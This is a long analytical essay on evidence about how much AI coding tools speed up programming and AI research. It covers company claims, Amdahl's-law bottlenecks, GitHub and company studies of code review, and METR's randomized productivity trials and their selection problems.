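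A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. If a model wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher has chosen badly and 20% when the researcher has chosen well, it wins more than half of all comparisons only if researchers choose badly more than 68% of the time (0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5, where p is the share of bad choices). The test is good evidence that newer models choose better than older ones, but it doesn't show that they choose better than Anthropic's researchers.

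### Does choosing the problems matter most?

Anthropic expects that some readers may accept all of these results and still think Claude is a capable assistant that couldn't drive AI progress on its own, because it can't decide which problems are worth solving. The company concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that ability.

Clark and Favaro argue that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. A few have mattered a great deal, such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, but they arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude now does well. Clark and Favaro cite Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and say AI is increasingly automating the perspiration.

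Their cautious conclusion is that research accelerates even if Claude never learns to choose problems well. Setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who can hand over the rest can each direct far more of it. Their bolder conclusion is that judgment will improve as other abilities have. Models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny and later learned to, and the rise from 51% to 64% may be an early sign of the same pattern.

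The cautious version is the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on AI gaining a new ability. How much acceleration it implies depends on what else slows the work down. If setting direction took 5% of a researcher's time and everything else became instant, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 20x. In practice, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. Clark and Favaro also write that large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a company can run. Faster coding doesn't give a company more computer chips to run those experiments on. In the autumn of 2026, METR tested the conclusion more directly by using Anthropic's internal data to estimate whether the company's progress had accelerated.

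OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports evidence of a speedup. The company says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. Before June, they had run for less total time than the people worked. The median researcher by usage was spending more than $600 a day on agents at customer prices. Researchers were writing code faster, and each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

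These figures measure activity more than progress. An agent's running time counts whether or not its work is useful, and OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, which could explain the extra experiments. The agents also still needed people. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, but that they fit a broad impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

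### What the companies stand to gain or lose

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the tools that these figures describe, so they have a commercial interest in them. Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, and two companies took 70% of that market, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). The Next Web reported in the spring that Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year, most of it from coding, enterprise search and general productivity. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in 2026 and was aiming to go public at a value of up to $1 trillion. With both companies preparing to sell shares, Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) predicted "a drumbeat of dueling headlines". Google also has a commercial interest, since Pichai gave the 75% figure in a post promoting its cloud business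 to customers.

The claims could also hurt Anthropic. Telling lawmakers that its product may soon help build its own successor invites regulation of that product, and the same essay argues that the world should have the option of a verified pause in AI development. But warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it. The Next Web leaves open whether Anthropic's mixture of selling and warning is "principled transparency or strategic positioning".

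According to Redwood Research, Anthropic benefits if people think that AI is advancing quickly and that the company's forecasts were right, but its approach to preventing catastrophes relies partly on people trusting what it says about its models. Redwood Research therefore gives little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks and much more to precise statements in official documents. *When AI builds itself* meets that standard better than any of the executives' statements. It defines its code-share figure and reports results that weaken its case, including the 20% in the footnote. But Anthropic chose which measurements to publish, and outsiders can't check them against the underlying data.

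## The case that coding is faster but finished work is not

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures could all be right without much more useful software being finished. Someone has to decide what a new feature should do, write it, test it, review it and release it, and then people have to start using it. If AI speeds up only the writing, the other steps limit how much sooner all this can happen. Unlike the sceptical reading of METR's trial, this argument doesn't require programmers to be wrong about how fast they code.

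Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the faster step, and s is the speedup on that step. Suppose a feature takes a team 100 hours, 30 of them coding. If AI makes the coding 5x faster, it takes 6 hours. The other 70 hours stay the same, so the feature now takes 76 hours, which is 1.32x faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the feature would still take 70 hours, a speedup of 1.43x.

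The overall speedup depends heavily on how much of the job was coding. If coding took 60 of the 100 hours, the same 5x speedup would make the whole job 1.92x faster, and no coding speedup, however large, could make it more than 2.5x faster. People who agree on how much AI speeds up coding can therefore still disagree on how much it speeds up the whole job.

The law treats the time spent on the other steps as fixed, but AI can lengthen or shorten them. If faster coding gives reviewers more to read and the other steps grow from 70 hours to 80, the overall speedup falls to 1.16x. If AI also helps with testing and review, the speedup rises. The law also leaves out any gain from doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Researchers have to follow the work past the coding stage to measure how much the other steps slow it down.

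### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on who used its Copilot tools. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Comparing people within the same year would have been less reliable, because some of the supposed non-users were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

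The table shows the increase in each measure 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. Supervised agents work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
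|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

Demirer and colleagues found 109% more commits but only 20% more releases with supervised agents alone. The study is usually summarized with a wider gap, 180% more commits and 30% more releases. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the 180% includes autonomous agents and the 30% doesn't. The researchers left them out of the release figure because they couldn't separate an autonomous agent's contribution to a release from its user's.

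People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool seem to increase their output. To estimate how large this bias could be, the economists ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase in commits, while developers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, ended up with 23% more. Even if that entire 23% was bias, most of the 109% increase for supervised agents would remain. However, the averages give a lot of weight to people who code little. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

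Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. A gain passes up one stage according to

G(next) = (θ × G^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

G is the factor by which output has risen at the stage below, and θ is how strongly a stage depends on that output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, and when it is above one, plentiful code can make up for scarce effort. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ −3. Lines of code rose by 228%, a factor of 3.28, from which the formula gives factors of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and 1.09 for releases, which come three stages after commits. The measured factor for releases was 1.10.

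Under the same formula, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only about 9%. If the model is right, autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain possible from writing lines faster. But supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's maximum, so they must have helped with something besides writing lines. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the stages between writing code and releasing it, where agents did much better than the model predicted. They call the model highly stylized and treat the fitted numbers as suggestive.

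Release counts also have a weakness, because a project that publishes a new version every month can put three times as many improvements into each one without changing the count. Releases also lag behind coding, and in this study they rose gradually after adoption. For both reasons, 30% may understate how much more software these developers finished.

### More apps, but few new users

Sceptics have used counts of new software as a simple check on claims about productivity. If programmers had become several times faster, they argue, there should be far more software. Mike Judge makes this argument in his essay *Where's the Shovelware?*, whose title refers to low-quality software made in bulk.

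By 2026, developers were releasing more new software. Demirer and colleagues count 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, new apps fell to about 42,000 in January 2025, roughly a third of the monthly number in mid-2020, then rose to about 60,000 a month by mid-2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, saw little change. New projects on GitHub rose above their earlier trend from about the start of 2025, though merged pull requests rose more.

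AI coding is now common enough to affect such totals. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that US developers publish on GitHub. Still, store-wide counts can't show that AI coding caused the increase, and some of the new apps may exist because customers want AI products.

Extra software is now appearing, but sceptics can argue that few people use it. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google Play were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, even though the number of Apple apps rose sharply. Chrome's total continued to fall. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

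The share of apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number that reach ten may still have grown. If the share stays at 14%, any increase of more than half in the number of new apps outweighs the fall, and by April 2026 the number of new apps had at least doubled. Still, the flat totals are strong evidence against a large increase in use. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or people have limited attention and take time to find new ones.

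If customers' attention is the limit, the result has little bearing on AI research, because a tool that an AI company builds for its own researchers doesn't compete for customers in an app store. The study excludes such internal software and software that businesses sell to one another.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Unlike the thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, a company has executives who can reorganize its work around AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that tried this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April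 2026.

At the company studied, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. This left a gain of about 1.5x. AI may also have caused some of the shared increase, for example when a better model became available to everyone at once, so the researchers put its effect on the company's output between 1.5x and 2.09x.

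Much of this evidence counts against the bottleneck reading. The company merged most of the extra work, and the share of pull requests it merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have met the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests for features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

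Code review did not keep up with the added code. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1x while the number of reviewers grew 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, even after adjusting for size. Developers who adopted AI increased their output by 44% in repositories that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. The weaker result in older repositories is consistent with METR's finding of a slowdown in large, mature projects.

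The steady rate of reverts is only weak evidence that quality held up. A revert requires someone to notice a problem and undo the change, so the rate misses hidden defects, many outages and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues treat the steady rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say that none of their checks shows how much the added code accomplished. They also track the work only until it is merged. A merged pull request is closer to finished software than a line of code is, but customers may not have received twice as much value.

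### Bottlenecks in AI research and in society

AI companies depend on code review too. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't keep up with Claude's code. Anthropic says the bottleneck in computer security has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them, after Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones in its first weeks of use on important software.

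*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review in more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Because their rate was already low before coding agents were in use, AI can explain only part of the difference between them and everyone else.

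Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think more broadly that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI capabilities improve. They still consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The essay announces their new research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for treating AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

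Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them. They attribute the first view to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's harshest critics. They use medicine as an example, where a common response to predictions that AI will soon cure most diseases is that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree, but regard this as only the "starting point" of analysis, and would next ask how to make drug testing faster. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's risks, so that safety doesn't depend only on aligning models.

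Kapoor and colleagues' argument about society is weak evidence about what happens inside an AI company, because a company can change its procedures much faster than a health system can. They argue separately that most tests of whether AI can automate research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. If that gap persists, companies will still need people to do the open-ended part, even if those companies are willing to reorganize. But one early test can't establish that the gap will persist, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

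### Can organizations remove the bottleneck?

One objection is that organizations notice bottlenecks and have strong reasons to remove them. The company that He and colleagues studied did so quickly. AI reviewers covered about 19% of its pull requests at first and about 84% by the end, overtaking human reviewers within months of the announcement. Delays grew through 2025, until the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging. They then shrank in early 2026.

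Human review didn't get faster, however. Among pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company caught up by sending a smaller share of its code through careful review. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while total volume tripled, so roughly nine times as many went through without human review.

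The company removed a bottleneck if AI reviewers are good enough, but otherwise it removed a safeguard, and the resulting problems may appear later. Anthropic, where Claude now reads every proposed code change, tested the tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so AI review can catch some problems that people don't. But the test didn't measure how often Claude catches the bugs that people normally find.

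The GitHub data give the reply more support. Newer tools help at later stages, as shown by the 72% rise in pull requests from autonomous agents, and supervised agents added about twice as much to releases as autocomplete did. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and finished software may narrow as AI takes over more of the steps in between. The gap remained in early 2026, but finished work was already rising. The evidence therefore suggests that finished software has increased, but much less than code.

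Changes like these take time. The company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to double its output under nearly ideal conditions. He and colleagues compare this with the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which made firms more productive only after they reorganized their work. Removing one bottleneck also leaves another. Suppose 20 of the 70 hours that AI left untouched in the team's feature were spent on review. If AI halves them, the whole job takes 66 hours instead of 76, and the speedup rises from 1.32x to 1.52x. Even if coding and review took no time, the speedup would be 2x until the team shortened the other 50 hours. In AI research, some of those hours are spent waiting for experiments, and reorganizing can't shorten that wait much if a company lacks the computing power to run them faster.

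## Does the 2025 slowdown apply to other developers and newer tools?

METR's early-2025 trial studied experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well, with the AI models of that spring. If the models caused the slowdown, it should have disappeared as models improved. If the programmers' knowledge of their own code caused it, it could persist among people like them but might never have applied to new employees or new projects. The trial can't separate these causes because METR couldn't randomly assign experience. The best evidence comes from other trials and from METR's attempt to repeat its own.

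### What other trials found

The early trials found gains. In a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster. Cui and colleagues then ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that AI raised the number of tasks these developers completed by 26%, and that less experienced developers gained more.

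In an internal trial in 2024, Google timed 96 of its engineers on one complex task. The trial tested code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code, and one that turns plain-language instructions into code, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026). *Echoes of AI* (2025), which reports a separate randomized trial on software maintenance, puts the average speedup in Google's trial at 21%, but notes that the effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for the engineers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

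Few of the newer trials compare AI with no AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared students who had a coding agent with students who had only a restricted chatbot, partly because a complete ban on AI is hard to enforce. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using two different models. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports a trial in which Anthropic gave Claude Code to some social scientists and not others. The table compares these trials with METR's two.

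| Trial and setting | Tool | Sample | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023: a set exercise | Copilot | Developers | Time on the task | 55.8% faster |
| Cui and colleagues: ordinary work at three companies | Copilot | 4,867 developers | Completed tasks | 26% more |
| Google, 2024: a set task | Three in-house features | 96 engineers | Time on the task | About 21% faster |
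| METR, early 2025: own open-source projects | Mostly Cursor | 16 experienced programmers | Time per task | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025: own open-source projects | Latest tools, including agents | 57 experienced programmers | Time per task | 18% less time for returning participants, 4% less for new ones |
| Balepur and colleagues: a small browser game | Agent against restricted chatbot | 54 students | Accuracy, time and understanding | Faster and more accurate, but lower understanding |
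| METR, late 2026: speeding up a training script | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | Participants in a pilot | Human hours to reach the same result | 1.8x faster with Fable 5 |
| Faisal, on Anthropic's 2026 trial: own research | Free Claude Code against no offer | 960 social scientists | Projects started and papers finished | 14% more projects, no clear change in papers |

METR's early-2025 trial is the only one here that found a slowdown. It used better models than the trials by Peng, Cui and Google, so model quality can't explain the whole pattern. The kind of tool might explain part of it, because checking a whole change from an agent takes longer than checking one suggested line. But the people and the code also differed. A set exercise suits AI because the instructions contain nearly everything the tool needs, whereas METR's programmers relied on knowledge that nobody had written down.

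Several sources support an explanation based on experience. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) goes further than the summary of Cui and colleagues' results above, describing little or no measurable speedup among senior developers who knew their code. It also cites a review of 39 studies, which concluded that the effect depends strongly on the task, the developer's experience and how well they know the code. However, one study listed in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* found that AI cut the time developers needed by about half, but that less experienced people gained less. Beginners may have more to gain from a tool but also be worse at noticing its mistakes.

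Balepur and colleagues' trial shows both effects. Students had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either a chatbot or an agent. Those who knew more web programming did better with the chatbot, but with the agent this knowledge made little difference to the code's accuracy. The agent users then got more questions about their own code wrong than the chatbot users did. When all the students had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group lost most of its advantage, so a trial that stopped after the first task would have shown only the benefit.

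### How far one trial can generalize

METR's first result could be correct for its 16 programmers and still be a poor guide to other people. A post on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, tries to quantify that uncertainty. A single trial shows how much results vary between its own tasks, but not how much they would vary if someone repeated it with different people and projects. The post therefore uses an estimate of that variation from collections of repeated medical and economic trials.

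The post estimates a 66% to 79% probability that early-2025 AI slowed programmers on average, depending on the assumptions. If results vary as much between AI trials as between economic trials, it estimates that another trial could plausibly find anything from a 2.8x slowdown to a 2.4x speedup, even without better models. The exact range depends on how well the comparison with economics holds, since METR's data can't show how much results vary between trials. But on any of these assumptions, METR's trial is weak evidence about programmers in general, and a gain at Microsoft doesn't contradict it.

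### Time per task and tasks per week

The trials also measured different things. METR measured how long each task took, while Cui and colleagues counted how many tasks programmers completed. One measure can be converted into the other if a programmer works the same number of hours on the same kinds of task, one at a time. In that case, completing 26% more tasks means spending about 21% less time on each (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79).

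The change in time per task can overstate or understate the change in weekly output. Suppose a programmer codes for 20 hours a week and each task takes her four hours, so she finishes five. If AI cuts each task to 3.2 hours, she works 1.25x faster and saves four hours a week, but if she spends those hours in meetings, she still finishes five tasks. Now suppose that with an agent each task takes five hours from start to finish, 25% longer than before, but she can run two at once. She then finishes eight tasks a week, 60% more.

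Estimates of the same tool's effect on the same measure can differ between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

"55.8% faster" is also ambiguous. It could mean 55.8% less time, which is a 2.26x speedup, or 55.8% more work per hour, which is a 1.56x speedup. Peng and colleagues timed the task, so 2.26x is more likely to be right.

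Wittig and Mailach (*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, 2026) found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, with a typical study using about five. They conclude that assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple claim about every setting.

### METR's second trial

A repeat with the same measure and similar people avoids many of these problems. METR began one in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 programmers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial and 47 were new. They had a median of ten years' experience. The new recruits brought a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR again assigned AI use at random for each task.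 By then, many open-source programmers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR (2026) reports the second and third results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference or slowed people down slightly.

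The change between the two trials is more informative. The returning programmers took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, compared with 1.19 times for the original group, a fall of about 31% in the ratio. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives an interval of about 5% to 50% for the fall, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the earlier figure includes six people who didn't return, and the ten who did had gained months of practice with AI. The comparison suggests the slowdown was at least partly temporary, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better tools.

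The new recruits had a smaller estimated saving than the other group, even though they had more of the small, young projects where AI should help most. This is harder to explain, since one would expect the opposite if large, familiar codebases were the only cause of the original slowdown. But the intervals are wide enough that the true order could be reversed, and different kinds of people may be missing from each group.

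### Why METR distrusted its own data

METR considers these figures an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. More programmers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they chose. As a result, some who expected large benefits from AI didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

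In surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Another compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that would take longest by hand, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

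Agents made the timing less reliable. A programmer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs has to decide how much of that time belongs to each task. If she counts all of it for both tasks, AI looks slower than it is. Some programmers also said the quality of their work, including how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed between tasks with and without AI. Others chose different kinds of work when they had an agent, so time saved on a given task might not reflect the value of what they produced. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing people and tasks.

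A hypothetical example shows how withheld tasks can hide a speedup. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 4.8 hours each, a saving of only 4%, and the other four to one hour each.

- All ten tasks would take 50 hours by hand and 32.8 with AI, which is 34% less time, or a speedup of 1.52x.
- If she withholds the four tasks that AI helps most, the six left would take 30 hours by hand and 28.8 with AI. The trial then measures a saving of 4%, or 1.04x.

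Random assignment can't fix this, because she chooses which tasks to submit before they are assigned. But METR's survey figure is the share of programmers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. Suppose four out of ten programmers are like her, and the other six have only ordinary tasks on which AI saves 4%. The trial still measures a speedup of 1.04x, but the true saving across all ten people's work is 16%, or 1.19x. METR similarly says that selection seems to affect only a minority of people and tasks, which limits the bias, though it still thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds.

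The example assumes that the programmer knows which tasks AI will speed up. If the four withheld tasks would have taken five hours with AI, leaving them out would not hide a speedup. In the first trial, programmers wrongly expected AI to save time overall, though they had some sense of which tasks it suited. The size of the bias therefore depends on how accurately programmers predict AI's effect on each task.

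### What differences between people and tasks reveal

TFD (2026), an outside analyst, used METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to estimate that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where the programmers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

So the forecasts contained some information, and the withheld tasks probably had larger speedups than the submitted ones. But a seven-percentage-point difference is small compared with a claimed fall from 20 hours to two. The hour threshold also favors long tasks, since AI can't save an hour on a 40-minute task, so task length may explain part of the difference. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and deliberately chose one that tended to produce a larger gap.

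TFD also estimated a separate effect for each programmer. In this model, the average time saving was 7%, and the largest among programmers who stayed in the trial was 25%, a 1.33x speedup. Such models pull individual estimates toward the average when there is little data on each person, so the true differences between programmers may be larger.

To see how much selection could matter, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that these resembled the high end of those observed. This raised the estimated time saving to about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD stresses that the calculation can't correct for the bias, because nobody has data on the missing work. Half is a generous assumption, since METR believes selection affected only a minority. But the second assumption excludes the tenfold savings that some programmers described, so the true speedup could be above or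 below 1.25x.

### How each side interprets the failed trial

People who believe the speedup is already large see the refusals as evidence, because programmers turned down paid work on their own projects rather than do half of it without AI. This is good evidence that they valued AI more than before, but weaker evidence that it made them faster, since most of the programmers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.

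Sceptics can point out that METR's trials have still not measured a clear gain. Bowley says the new trial broke down because developers now rely on AI so much that they won't work without it. This overstates the problem, which METR saw in a minority of developers. Bowley also doubts that anyone can still design an effective controlled experiment when everyone uses AI.

Bowley nonetheless accepts that AI is making coding faster. His main objection, which fits the bottleneck reading, is that both METR trials timed individuals on open-source tasks, so even a perfect version would reveal little about teams that have to coordinate and release a product. He cites a report by CircleCI, which makes tools for testing and releasing software. The report found that coding had sped up, while less code reached production and instability increased. Bowley thinks teams with good testing and release practices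 benefit from AI, but they are a small part of the industry, and for most others faster coding probably does harm at later stages.

The data are consistent with a modest average speedup in late 2025 and much larger gains for some people or tasks missing from the sample. They give little support to the idea that the same programmers were still 19% slower with AI. They can't distinguish a typical speedup of 1.2x from one of 1.5x, and METR didn't try to measure in its trial whether the faster tasks led to more finished software.

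### What could replace the design

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept working without AI. It could also have each person use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting the same effect. It could instead give everyone the same task, which would stop participants from choosing what the trial measures but make the work less like their usual work.

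The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper version of the fixed-task design. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes a person without AI, then time people doing it with the newest tools. For example, they might estimate that an unaided programmer would need 80 hours to build a basic JavaScript interpreter. The post estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks, averaging one hour each with AI, would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in fields such as AI research. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the speedup would depend on an estimate. If the interpreter would take only 40 hours without AI, the reported speedup would be twice the true one.

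METR's fixed-task pilot, published on November 30, 2026, used a measured comparison instead. METR randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the company's older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

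Everyone in the pilot had AI, so nobody had to give it up, but this also means the pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made this task 1.5x faster than working by hand, Fable 5 would make it 2.7x faster. If Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, Fable 5 would make it 1.8x faster. The pilot covers one task with a clear numerical score, which suits AI, so the result may not apply to maintaining a large project. It does show that an estimate for one model can soon be out of date for the next.

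Anthropic's trial with social scientists, published in December 2026, avoided refusals by offering AI to some people without forbidding it to the others. Faisal reports that 400 of the 960 researchers received two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more research projects than the 560 in the control group. They submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, with an interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more.

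Faisal's headline finding is that people given AI access finished no extra papers, but the interval includes a worthwhile gain, and six months is short for academic work. The control group could also use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given access. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering free access, which is probably smaller than the effect of using AI.

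Anthropic followed another 248 researchers separately because they already used coding agents. These early adopters started 24% more projects and posted 27% more papers, but the team that ran the trial doesn't attribute the differences to agents, since the group may have been more productive to begin with. Leaving them out of the random assignment made the comparison fairer, but it also means that this trial, like METR's, provides little evidence about the people who use agents most.

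## Can people's estimates of their own speedup be trusted?

The people who use coding agents most are hard to recruit for a trial, but many of them will answer a survey. They report much larger speedups than METR's trials have measured. People who think AI already speeds up research a lot trust these reports because they come from those who know the work best. Sceptics dismiss them because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But the surveys differ a good deal in their questions and respondents, and some deserve more weight than others.

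### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about speed, meaning how AI had changed the time their tasks took, and three about value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median answer was 3x for speed and ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the three value questions.

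The first value question asked how many months people would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". Another asked how many "people just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" their team would have to hire to replace them if those people had no AI. The last asked what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without AI.

METR designed two of its questions to give matching answers. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say that they could have produced half its value in one month without AI. But the answers differed meaningfully. METR also expected people to name more copies of themselves than months, since several people sharing a job lose time coordinating, but the answers didn't clearly show that. So part of the spread from 1.4x to 2x comes from how the questions were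 worded.

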